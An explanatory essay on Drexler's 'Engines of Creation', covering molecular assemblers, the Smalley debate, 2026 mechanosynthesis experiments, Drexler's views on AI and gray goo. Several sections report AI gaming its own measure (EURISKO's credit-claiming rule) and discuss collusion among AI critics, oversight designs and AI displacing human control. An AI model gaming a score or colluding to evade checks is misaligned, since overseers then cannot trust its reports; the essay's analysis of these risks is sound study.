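# Drexler's Engines of Creation (1986): molecular assemblers, artificial intelligence and gray goo

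## The book and its central idea, the molecular assembler

*Engines of Creation*, subtitled *The Coming Era of Nanotechnology*, is a popular science book that the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published in 1986, when he was a research affiliate at the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Drexler argued that engineers would learn to build machines the size of large molecules, and that these machines could make almost anything, including more machines like themselves, from cheap raw materials. He also argued that people should decide what to do about this before it happened. The first of the book's three parts explains the technology and artificial intelligence, and discusses how far anyone can foresee either. The second describes what they might do for spaceflight, medicine and wealth, and the third covers the dangers and the institutions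 that Drexler thought could contain them.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of the MIT laboratory, wrote the foreword. He called the book's thinking "technically sound" but warned that looking far ahead is like building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning", which needs several supports at every level.

The physicist Richard Feynman had already proposed building with atoms in a 1959 talk, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He imagined factories that build smaller factories, until tiny machines can arrange single atoms. People rarely discussed the talk until Drexler revived it in the 1980s, according to the essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* Feynman planned to shrink existing machinery. Drexler's first paper on the subject, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, started instead with the molecules of living cells. These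 are already small enough, and several proteins do the work of machine parts, so the task, as *Nanotechnology's spring* in the magazine Works in Progress retells it, is to make biology more machinelike. Drexler called the result "nanotechnology", but people now use the word for almost any work with very small structures. They usually call what he meant "molecular nanotechnology".

### From ribosomes to assemblers

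A chemist who stirs two substances together cannot control where their molecules meet, and so can seldom replace one particular hydrogen atom among a hundred on the surface of a large molecule. In chapter 1, Drexler proposes holding a reactive molecule, moving it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, and keeping it there so that a bond forms. A molecular assembler is a machine that does this repeatedly under the control of a program.

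The case that a molecular assembler could exist begins with biology. Every living cell contains programmable molecular machines called ribosomes, which link small molecules (amino acids) into proteins in an order that a strand of RNA specifies. Ribosomes do not need any special property of life to work, since by 1986 biologists had taken them apart into more than fifty pieces and got the pieces to reassemble in a test tube.

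Drexler next claims that people can design new proteins. This looked doubtful in 1986, because a protein's shape determines what it does, and nobody could predict how a natural protein chain would fold. Drexler answered that this is a problem for scientists, who study natural proteins that need not fold in ways that are easy to predict, but engineers can limit themselves to chains whose folding is easy to predict.

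Designed proteins would then build machines from better materials than protein, which dries out, freezes, cooks and makes poorer tools than steel. An enzyme-like machine might make a diamond fibre by adding carbon atoms layer by layer, and a programmable version might make small solid parts out of ceramic or metal. The assemblers are the second generation of machines, made from those parts. They would tolerate vacuum and heat, exert more force and move more precisely than protein machines.

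Finally, Drexler argues that physical law allows all this. He grants that quantum uncertainty makes the positions of electrons fuzzy, but says an atom's heavy nucleus keeps the atom as a whole well in place. Heat is a worse problem because it makes everything at this scale vibrate. In response, he points to the machinery that copies DNA in some cells, which makes fewer than one error in 100 billion operations because it proofreads its work. Assemblers might have to proofread too. He argues that evolution never produced an assembler because it proceeds by small changes and cannot shut down the whole protein system to replace it.

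From this Drexler concludes that assemblers "definitely are feasible" and that they will arrive "within ten to fifty years", between 1996 and 2036. The first claim is stronger than his argument supports. Cells prove that some programmable molecular machines work, but not that rigid ones made of diamond would, and Drexler himself notes that no cell makes diamond fibre. Almost all the uncertainty is therefore about the step from protein to harder materials, which the most serious critics later challenged. A heading in chapter 1 refers to "universal assemblers", but Drexler concedes in a note at the back of the book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist" (quoted in Freitas and Merkle, *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, 2004).

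### A machine that copies itself

A single assembler would be too slow to serve as a factory. At the million atoms a second Drexler assumes, it would take about 1.6 trillion years to put together a kilogram of carbon. In Chapter 4, he proposes having assemblers build more assemblers first.

The basic assembler in *Engines of Creation* has a mechanical arm, takes its instructions from a molecular tape much as a ribosome does, and contains about a million atoms. A replicator, a machine able to copy itself, also needs more arms, tape readers, parts that process chemicals, and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. In a passage that Freitas and Merkle reproduce, Drexler puts the total at less than 150 million atoms, then raises it to a billion to leave a margin for error. Working at a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or roughly seventeen minutes,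 about as fast as bacteria reproduce in good conditions.

A population that starts with one replicator in a bottle of suitable chemicals doubles every 1,000 seconds. The masses below assume that each replicator is mostly carbon and so weighs about 2×10⁻¹⁷ kg.

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Number of replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 68.7 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 18 hours | 66 | 7×10¹⁹ | about 1.5 tonnes |
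| 38 hours | 138 | 3×10⁴¹ | slightly more than the Earth |

After ten hours there is still hardly enough to see. Four-fifths of the way from one replicator to a planet's weight of them, on the clock, the mass is far below that of a mountain range. Drexler adds at once that the chemicals in the bottle would run out long before the later stages, so the lower rows are an illustration of doubling and no kind of forecast. What he does take from the sum is economic: after the first replicator, productive equipment costs next to nothing, since it makes itself, and goods come down towards the price of dirt and sunlight. (What might happen if replicators escaped the bottle and found their own raw materials is the subject of a later chapter.)

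### Repairing cells, and waiting for the repair

Chapters 7 to 9 apply assemblers to the human body. Drugs act on molecules but reach them by drifting at random, while surgeons work to a plan but use blades that are enormous compared with a cell. Drexler's cell repair machine would work on individual molecules according to a plan. It would enter a cell, identify damaged molecules by touch, look up their correct structure in a database and rebuild them. Drexler says nature already performs each of these operations separately: white blood cells move through tissue, viruses enter cells, antibodies recognise particular proteins, digestive enzymes take molecules apart, and dividing cells make every molecule they contain.

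Drexler works out some of this in fair detail. If a cell were a kilometre across, one repair device would be as big as a three-storey house, a million of them would fill the cell, and a computer thirty storeys high would direct them. To correct mutations, the machine would compare the same stretch of DNA from several cells and keep the version that most of them share. If mutations have altered one letter in every million in each cell, a three-way comparison fails at any given spot about once in a million million.

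Drexler regarded ageing as molecular damage like any other, which the same machines would reverse. He guessed that medical progress would keep someone aged thirty in 1986 alive into the 2040s or 2050s, when rejuvenation might be possible. He conceded that human researchers might take centuries to write the programs for cell repair, but expected very fast AI systems to do it in a year.

Drexler saw cryonics as an option for people who would die before cell repair machines existed. The practice, which the physics teacher Robert Ettinger had proposed in 1962, involves freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* records a talk in which Drexler had already made the case, at a life-extension meeting in May 1985. Chapter 9 argues that today's doctors must keep tissue functioning because they depend on it to heal itself, whereas a repair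 machine would need only the tissue's structure. Memory and personality, Drexler argues, are durable patterns in the way brain cells have grown together, and they do not vanish when the heart stops. Existing methods can hold these patterns in place. The chemical glutaraldehyde ties proteins to their neighbours, and protective fluids let tissue cool into a glass without forming ice. On this argument, doctors need to master only preservation now and can leave revival to their successors.

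The argument is neat, but it can't be refuted on its own terms until somebody knows what the successors can do, which is also its weakness, and forty years later there are no cell repair machines. Electron microscopes show that fixation preserves the visible structure of cells, but Drexler moves quickly past the question of whether it preserves everything on which a particular person's memory depends.

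### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

For some years the public debate was mostly about the consequences of nanotechnology. When *Whole Earth Review* published the science journalist Simson Garfinkel's challenge to the technical details, the magazine said in its introduction to his article that the debate so far had assumed nanotechnology would come (Garfinkel, 1990).

Drexler turned his ideas into a doctoral thesis at MIT and then a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). The 1986 book has assemblers floating in a vat, whereas *Nanosystems* describes a factory that would fit on a desk. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the machinery sorts them and joins them into progressively larger parts over ten stages. According to Freitas and Merkle's summary, the factory would make an object of about a kilogram and 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour. The factory could build another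 factory, but its smallest working parts are fixed in place, and nothing in it moves around copying itself. This removes much of what made the original picture alarming. Both versions still rely on the same physics of bonding molecules by position, and critics of one are generally critics of the other.

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had drawn him into nanotechnology. By 1997 he was describing the problems of "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" in a Los Angeles Times article, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He set out both problems in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001.

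Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves more than the one atom being moved. Perhaps five to fifteen nearby atoms shift together, in a space about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, and a machine would need a finger on each of them to control the outcome. The fingers are also made of atoms, so they would be too fat to all fit in that space. They would also be too sticky, because an atom might bond to the finger carrying it and not come off. If Smalley was right, physical law rules out the assembler, however people try to build it.

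Drexler replied in an open letter. The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the whole exchange in December 2003, with an introduction by its editor, as Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them. In his proposal, the machine positions a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another.

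Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do the job, but raised a different objection. He pointed out that enzymes work in water and cannot make anything that water destroys. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, or titanium. If Drexler's machines use water, they can make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and if they do not, they need a kind of chemistry that nobody knows. This objection concerns the step from protein machines to harder ones, and does not challenge the ribosome or protein design.

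In his second letter, Drexler replied that his proposed factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together and keep them away from everything else they might react with. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would choose different reactants or a different target. Smalley, unconvinced, wrote that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "a very, very short list". He ended by accusing Drexler and his circle of frightening children.

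Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. The ribosome is a counterexample to Smalley's objection, and Smalley more or less stopped defending it. Smalley also overstated the need for water, since some enzymes keep working in organic solvents with hardly any water present. But his last question was a good one. Drexler could cite calculations and analogies from ordinary chemistry, but no list of reactions that anyone had carried out by positioning molecules without water to build something.

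Drexler had asked in both letters for an independent scientific review. A committee of the US National Academies provided one in 2006 in *A Matter of Size*, which considered his proposals as part of a review of the federal nanotechnology programme. The committee neither endorsed nor dismissed them. It judged that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that the manufacturing he proposed would eventually attain, and it wanted experiments that would tie the theory to measurable results.

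The physicist Richard Jones makes a different criticism, most recently in *The slow road to digital matter*, on the blog Soft Machines. He doubts that a hostile scientific establishment explains the slow progress, as some of Drexler's supporters claim, because proving a Nobel laureate wrong is good for a career and American quarrels did not constrain laboratories in China. Jones listed six practical obstacles in 2005 and sees little progress on them since. His deeper objection is to the lesson Drexler drew from cells. Jones argues that cells prove some nanotechnology is possible but are poor evidence for Drexler's kind. Inside a cell, random thermal motion batters everything, surfaces stick together, and water is so viscous at that scale that inertia hardly matters. Biology uses these conditions, through molecules that assemble themselves and change shape, and does not work like a small version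 of mechanical engineering.

This objection is strongest against cell repair machines, which would have to work in wet conditions. A sealed factory operating in a vacuum would avoid part of the problem. Still, developments since 1986 support Jones's view of where progress would come from. He cites synthetic molecular motors, self-folding DNA structures, and the particles that deliver messenger RNA in covid vaccines, all of which owe more to biology or chemistry than to mechanical engineering.

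### What laboratories can do in 2026

Many biochemists in 1986 thought protein design was the hardest part of the plan, but it has worked. In 2003 David Baker's group at the University of Washington made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. Drexler was right that designing a protein is a different problem from predicting how a natural one folds. The other half of the prize went to AI researchers for their work on prediction, which is now largely solved too. Yet nobody has used designed proteins to build a more rugged generation of programmable machines, which was Drexler's reason for wanting them.

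The statistician Cosma Shalizi read the book around 1990 and was convinced by it, but by 2004 he had stopped believing its central forecast. In July 2026 he added reflections to the notebook page *Nanotechnology*, observing that even people Drexler inspired ended up with technology that is "wet, stochastic and dirty". He does not attribute this to stupidity or prejudice among scientists. He still strongly recommends *Engines of Creation* as a model of serious speculation, and thinks that without it real nanotechnology would have come later or not at all.

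Two months before Shalizi wrote, a laboratory belonging to CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa reported the closest thing yet to what Smalley had asked for. According to *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the site Somewhereville, the Canadian Bank Note Company bought CBN Nano's predecessor, Nanofactory Corporation, in 2017. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, long-standing advocates of Drexler's programme, have co-written papers from the laboratory.

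The method builds on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which maps a surface using a tiny electric current between the surface and a sharp tip. These microscopes have moved atoms for decades. In 1989, IBM researchers used xenon atoms to spell the company's logo, and Time's *The Engines of Creation* credits this with bringing the subject into research laboratories. The xenon atoms only rested on a surface, whereas the Ottawa group uses positioning to make strong chemical bonds.

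Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, invert the usual arrangement. Tall molecules stand on one surface, and a flat silicon chip hangs above them as the building site. Each molecule has three legs, a rigid cage and, on top, a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom. The researchers first strip two hydrogen atoms from the chip, exposing two reactive silicon atoms. They remove the iodine with a voltage, line up the molecule with the exposed silicon, set the voltage to zero and bring the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre. The carbon pair bonds to the silicon. When the surfaces draw apart, the weaker link below the carbon breaks and the pair stays on the chip.

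This happened as intended in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. The group placed nine pairs, or eighteen carbon atoms, in the shape of an X, and also added second pairs on top of earlier ones to make four-carbon chains. The steps that lengthened the chains succeeded 92% and 84% of the time. All of this took place in a vacuum, without water, at 4 degrees above absolute zero.

*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, is an even better test of the dispute between Drexler and Smalley, partly because so many of its attempts failed. The researchers tried the same molecule on bare silicon without preparing the site, and only 107 of 197 attempts left carbon behind. Often the molecule tore a silicon atom out of the chip instead, and when two such holes lay close together, the neighbouring atoms sometimes rearranged themselves spontaneously. These failures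 illustrate Smalley's objection well. But the researchers then changed the conditions, as Drexler had said a designer would. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 trials, 100 of them at the milder temperature of 77 kelvin.

Reliable positional chemistry without water is therefore possible for a few reactions, though Smalley's "very, very short list" is still very short. These results remain very far from an assembler. At 93% per step, an uncorrected sequence of a hundred steps would finish without error about once in 1,400 tries, and Drexler's replicator calls for a billion atoms. Each placement uses up a tool molecule, and the operators stop to take an image after every small approach, whereas Drexler assumes a rate of a million atoms a second. The machine doing the placing is a laboratory microscope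 in a cryogenic vacuum chamber, and so far it has built a pattern of carbon on silicon, with no moving parts.

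## What the book said about artificial intelligence

Assemblers would need designs that specify every atom of what they build, and Drexler expected computers to do most of the design work. Chapter 5 of *Engines of Creation* explains how computers might come to do this and how fast they would be, and chapter 11 discusses what could go wrong. In 1986, artificial intelligence (AI) mostly meant programs that followed rules written by people, and many educated readers still doubted that a machine could think.

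### Engineering before conversation

The usual test of machine intelligence was one that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. Drexler thought this a poor guide to what was coming, because it measures likeness to a human being, and a machine could transform the world without being humanlike. He therefore distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world and would mainly produce automated engineering, from social AI, which deals with human minds. A program would need a great deal of social AI to pass Turing's test.

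Drexler expected automated engineering to come before programs that could converse like people, because designs can be tested against physical laws. A program can propose a design, simulate it, discard it if it fails and vary it if it succeeds, without knowing what people find funny or insulting. This fits the account of thought that opens the chapter, in which minds become ordered as species do, through variation and selection. Only people can judge conversation, and to converse well a program would have to absorb much of what a person learns by living among others.

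Drexler's main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat at Stanford University. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which created, altered and scored others. Lenat tried it on the science fiction game Traveller, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of warships and then fight. The journalist George Johnson describes in *Eurisko, The Computer With A Mind Of Its Own*, for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, how EURISKO designed ships, simulated battles, adjusted the fleet and fought again. The changes were random at first, but patterns soon emerged, such as more ships and more armour. EURISKO also scored the worth of each concept out of 1,000. In the simulated battles, ships could easily carry enough armour against energy guns, so the energy gun's score fell from 500 to 100.

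EURISKO's fleet won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules, and a new EURISKO fleet won in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. Some people have doubted that the program deserved even 40%, because Lenat became protective of his software and outsiders could not check. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* recounts that his old files, including material for EURISKO and Traveller, have since turned up in a public archive of Stanford's computers.

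Even if we accept Lenat's own figure, two victories in a game are weak evidence for automated engineering. The Traveller rulebook completely and exactly described the world in which the ships had to work, but engineers designing a jet engine have no such description.

EURISKO also produced a rule that quickly reached a very high score without discovering anything. When another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers and got part of the credit. Lenat had meant the score to measure usefulness. A person had to read the program's output to find out why this rule had scored so high.

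### A year's work in ten seconds

Drexler proposed that researchers could copy the brain if they never understood intelligence well enough to program it. Molecular machines would map a brain's structure. Engineers would then build devices that responded to signals as each type of nerve cell does, and connect them in the same pattern. This would require knowing what each part does, but not how the parts together produce a thought.

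Such a copy would also be fast. A nerve cell takes around a thousandth of a second to respond, and nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at most. Electronic switches respond in less than a billionth of a second, and their signals travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Based on these figures, Drexler assumed a million-fold speed-up.

The human brain runs on about 15 watts. If the copy used the same energy for each operation and performed a million times as many per second, it would need 15 megawatts, enough to bring two tonnes of ice water to the boil every minute. An engineer who works eight hours every day works about 10.5 million seconds a year. The machine would do that much work in about ten seconds, and more than three centuries' worth in an hour.

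The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to thinking. Engineers also wait for test results, and this machine would lose the equivalent of 19,000 years of thought in a one-week wait. Drexler's argument is stronger for design within known physics, where simulation can replace many tests, than for discovering new facts.

Assemblers and AI would then speed each other up. Automated engineers would design better assemblers, and assemblers would build smaller, faster computers that let the automated engineers run even faster. Drexler expected this to continue until designs reached limits set by nature, such as the strength of chemical bonds and the speed of light. His argument did not require both technologies to arrive together, since either would hasten the other.

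### Machines with goals, and states without people

The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Drexler accepted that AI would build better AI, and argued that systems thinking much faster than people could out-plan whole societies as well as individuals. They might serve people or displace them, depending on their goals.

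Drexler's other fear in chapter 11 is that a state could use obedient machines against its own people. Even the worst governments have depended on their subjects to grow food, make weapons and fill the army, which gave rulers a reason to keep most of them alive. A state with replicators to do its manufacturing and AI to do its planning and policing would no longer have that reason. It could oppress its people more thoroughly than any earlier tyranny, or get rid of them. Perfectly obedient AI makes this danger worse, so a method for making AI reliable would address at most one of the chapter's two fears.

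### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Drexler also borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineers who build things that must not fail. If a structure has more supports than it needs, one can break without the structure collapsing. As long as someone repairs it before others break, the whole is far more dependable than any single part. His cell repair machines would correct mutations on the same principle.

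Extra copies do nothing about a mistake in the design, however, since every copy contains it. Drexler proposed having independent teams design parts for the same job and then comparing the results. An AI system could also contain programs that look for faults in what other programs propose. He modeled this on the scientific community, where individual scientists are biased and occasionally dishonest, but their rivals gain by exposing mistakes, so the community is more reliable than its members. Another version, a proposal called "Agora", would set up a market in which simple programs sell services to one another and those that do poor work lose customers. Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller published the idea at length in 1988. Whole AI systems could also check one another, so that people could get a trustworthy answer without trusting any one of the systems.

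All of this depends on the parts failing independently, which an experiment from the same year as the book gives reason to doubt. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs to one specification without consulting each other, then ran every program on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 of the cases. That is far more than independent errors would produce, because people who work separately still find the same parts of a problem hard.

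Suppose three critics each miss one flaw in ten. If they err independently, all three miss about one flaw in a thousand. But if half of each critic's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three miss about one flaw in twenty, which is fifty times as many. A fourth critic with the same blind spot would hardly help. Developers train today's AI systems with similar methods on much of the same text, so these systems are likely to share blind spots.

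Shared goals would be worse than shared mistakes, because a critic that shares the proposer's goals has a reason to withhold criticism. The comparison with science fails here because scientists, even when they are rivals, don't belong to a group that could do without the rest of humanity. Drexler says that everything depends on the goals of AI systems, but the book has very little on how to give a machine a goal or check that it has the right one. EURISKO's credit-claiming rule had already shown that a system can satisfy the measure its designer wrote down without achieving what the designer intended.

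### Drexler's later answer

Drexler returned to the subject three decades later in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a long report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. By then many researchers worried about a single artificial agent that rewrites itself, becomes far more intelligent than people and pursues some goal without limit. Drexler argued that nobody needs to build such an agent. He expected AI to gradually automate human tasks, including AI research, and so speed up its own development. The improvement would take place across a whole industry of tools, without any machine having to modify itself.

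This industry produces a growing range of services, including the service of developing new ones. Drexler called the result comprehensive AI services. His favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might draw on psychology, geophysics and the history of philosophy, but its job is only to turn one text into another. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that almost any long-term goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler replied that this argument doesn't apply to a system with a bounded task, however intelligent it is, because the system has no long-term goal.

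Drexler adapted the report's section on collusion in January 2025 as *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, where he says Minsky had urged him to publish the idea around 1990. Collusion is easiest among a few similar parties who can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do. A designer can arrange the opposite conditions by having several different systems propose answers and critics with opposing objectives examine them. Any one critic could expose a deception. Messages pass only through a few chosen channels. The models stay fixed and carry no memory from one problem to the next, so they can't keep track of favours owed. People choose among the resulting plans, and specialised systems carry out the parts within set budgets.

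This improves on the 1986 remedy because it treats independence as something to engineer and lists the conditions for it. But those conditions can easily fail. A developer who runs a hundred copies of one model as a team, with a shared workspace and lasting memory, has provided nearly everything that makes collusion easy, and such teams are convenient and cheap to set up.

Drexler gives his fullest account of where goals come from in *The Resource Frame*, an essay he revised in January 2026. He argues that evolution kept the organisms that survived, so a drive to survive underlies everything animals do. Training instead keeps whatever model settings perform well on a task, regardless of the model's own survival. He compares this to breeding domestic animals for usefulness. He grants that language models learn from a vast record of people who wanted to live and gain power, and that they can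 reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. But he regards this as a learned pattern that developers can alter, and he worries more about systems that harm people by becoming very good at giving them what they appear to want. He admits in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that the essay's earlier title, *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, left out important qualifications.

Drexler also claims that the burden of proof falls mostly on pessimists, who must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, whereas he need only show that some designs stay under control. This is a fair point about what is possible, but it doesn't settle what people will build. His own book counts against him on that question, since he argued in 1986 that competition would drive AI forward whatever anyone preferred.

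The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo pressed this point in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several months of conversations with Drexler. Ngo thought it likely that services would replace people in many jobs before any general superhuman system existed, but he doubted that bounded services could compete with unified agents. He argued that many tasks are hard to divide into separate parts. To write his reply, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He also argued that a system able to learn any new task would be more efficient than hundreds that each need separate training.

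Ngo also argues that a company has no reason to keep a human chief executive who can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, or on another system's execution of it. Without the executive, the company is run by a set of narrow systems joined into one, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

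Ngo also noticed a parallel with nanotechnology. Drexler had moved from free-floating replicators to a factory with its machinery fixed in place, and he made a similar move in AI, from a self-improving mind to an industry that improves its products. The later versions do the useful work of the earlier ones with less risk, but they leave open what happens if somebody builds the earlier ones anyway. Owen Cotton-Barratt recommends Drexler's work in *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, but says the topics missing from it include when people would want agents. One commenter there complains that Drexler ignored such questions when others raised them about the 2019 report.

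Events since 2019 have partly supported both Drexler and Ngo. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model still fitted quite well, although language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". As he predicted, developers now assemble large systems from many models in limited roles. But most of these models are generalists that take on new tasks from a written instruction, which is closer to what Ngo expected.

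### The forecast and the brakes in 2026

Drexler expected automated engineering to arrive before fluent conversation, but conversation came first. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was human. Participants picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, when it was instructed to play a particular character, 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Engineering in the physical world was harder for AI to learn because people had already written down an enormous amount of conversation and nobody had a comparable record of engineering. Still, technical AI followed within a few years. At the leading laboratories in 2026, AI writes most of the code and carries out more and more of the research, so AI has begun to improve AI without help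 from assemblers.

Drexler did not think anyone could stop the development of AI. Every improvement brings profit or military strength, so a company or country that gave it up would fall behind those that continued. By his argument, only a world state could stop them all, and a state with that much power would come close to the oppressive one he feared.

Two recent American proposals test this. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Congress has not passed. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (Reason, November 2026). Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), he asks instead for outside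 testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next.

Drexler's argument counts against the ban unless other countries adopt it too. An agreement between countries may be easier to enforce than he supposed, because developers now train the strongest models in huge data centres, which are hard to hide. His argument is much weaker against Amodei's waiting period if the companies that wait have a lead over their rivals that is longer than the wait.

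## Gray goo and the plans for containing it

Drexler thought competition would bring both assemblers and AI, so chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* asks how people could live with them. Early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers because they had better parts, and Drexler expected replicators made of better materials than protein to beat living things for the same reason. Artificial plants with inedible leaves might crowd out real ones. Tough artificial bacteria might eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust in days. He wrote that people who followed nanotechnology called this the "gray goo problem". The replicators need not be gray or gooey, but the name was a reminder that something able to wipe out life might be less interesting than crabgrass.

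Drexler gives the term "gray goo" two short paragraphs in a book of fifteen chapters. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that writers had imagined self-copying machines displacing life since the 1910s, but the name was new and easy to remember. It reached a much larger readership in November 1986 through the magazine *Omni*, in an issue that also introduced many people to the word "nanotechnology".

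Gray goo, in the strict sense, is an accident in which a replicator built for a useful purpose escapes and keeps copying itself. People often confuse it with two other dangers in the book. Someone might deliberately build a destructive replicator as a weapon, or a state might use replicators that work exactly as intended to seize territory and rule or dispense with the people there. Each danger calls for a different remedy. Built-in safeguards can prevent an accident, but someone building a weapon will leave them out, and they don't restrain a state that uses replicators for conquest.

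### Buying time

Drexler thought accidents were the easiest of these to prevent. Simple replicators would have no intelligence and would not be designed to escape, so laboratories could isolate them behind walls or in space. In case one got out anyway, its designers could give it a counter that stopped it after a fixed number of generations. With a limit of thirty, one replicator could become about a billion, which would together weigh about 20 micrograms at the weight assumed earlier. Designers could also make it depend on an artificial "vitamin" found only in the laboratory, so it would starve outside.

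A mutation might disable the counter or remove the need for the vitamin, so Drexler also wanted replicators that could not evolve. They would carry spare copies of their instructions, compare them to repair damage, and shut down long before errors could build up. He added that living things are good at evolving partly because they have evolved that ability. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, and a replicator run by a computer would probably fail too.

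Theft was a harder problem because thieves can look for ways around safeguards. Drexler proposed giving people most of what they might want to steal. Limited assemblers would make houses, cars or toothbrushes but nothing outside their programming, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Researchers would get sealed assembler laboratories, small devices in which they could build and test anything they liked. Information could leave, but the device would destroy its contents if anyone tried to open it. This would keep dangerous objects inside, but their designs could still get out and be used by anyone who had an unrestricted assembler elsewhere.

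He therefore wanted to hide the route to the first assembler as well. The protein machines that built it would soon be obsolete, so the developers could destroy records of them without slowing their own work, and could ensure that no one person knew more than a small part of the system. This now looks like the least practical of his proposals. Scientists have developed protein design in the open, much of the software is free, and the Ottawa group that places carbon atoms on silicon publishes its methods.

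Drexler called these measures "delaying tactics". As with AI, he thought that only an oppressive state could stop independent development for good. The delay was necessary because a dangerous replicator would be easier to design than a defence against it, much as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. The replicator has to succeed in only one way, while the defence has to recognise and defeat every kind of replicator that an enemy might invent. People would therefore be able to build a dangerous replicator for some time before they could build the defence.

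For protection, Drexler proposed the active shield, an automated defence that would hunt dangerous replicators as white blood cells hunt germs. Engineers, hobbyists and automated design systems would develop it by competing inside sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others shields, much as EURISKO had developed its fleets through simulated battles. The best shields would then be tested in Earth-like environments in space.

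Drexler expected defence to win in the end because it so often has. Bodies resist bacteria, cells resist viruses, and police forces contain criminals. In each case the two sides use similar equipment, but the defender has prepared positions, local knowledge and larger reserves. He also expected the leading force, his name for whoever got assemblers first, to have automated engineers working a million times faster than people, so one year would give the shield's designers a head start equal to a million years of human work.

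The biological comparison is weaker than it looks. Immune systems fail constantly, as Drexler admits, and species survive because they have many members, but there is only one biosphere. Defence also has the million-year lead only if nobody else has fast automated engineers. Drexler acknowledges that he cannot predict the outcome of an open arms race between powers with assemblers. His confidence in defence therefore rests on the political assumption that the leading force will probably use its strength to keep opponents from catching up, so that the shield faces only what people can gather in secret.

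### Who should get there first

Chapter 12 discusses the politics in the context of the Cold War. Drexler briefly rejects personal restraint, because other researchers would carry on. He argues that a campaign for local bans could backfire, because it could succeed only where the people hold power and so might hand the lead to a more repressive state. By contrast, he thinks there is a reasonable case for giving up nuclear weapons, since bombs cannot occupy or govern a country and a population could still resist. He argues that resistance would be useless against replicators and AI.

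Drexler thought a worldwide ban with inspections was more promising but almost impossible to negotiate. Nuclear weapons need rare isotopes and large plants, whereas biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial value, and nobody could agree where to stop. Inspectors also couldn't find microscopic machines or software. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries and then trusting the conqueror.

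Racing ahead in secret was also dangerous, because the Soviet leadership would find out and might attack while it still could. A balance of power would not last if "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Drexler gives the most thought to developing the technology jointly with the Soviet Union. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union had flown a joint space mission in the 1970s, and that proper verification of an arms treaty would put each side's experts in the other's laboratories anyway. Still, equal strength would not keep either side safe if whoever attacked first would win.

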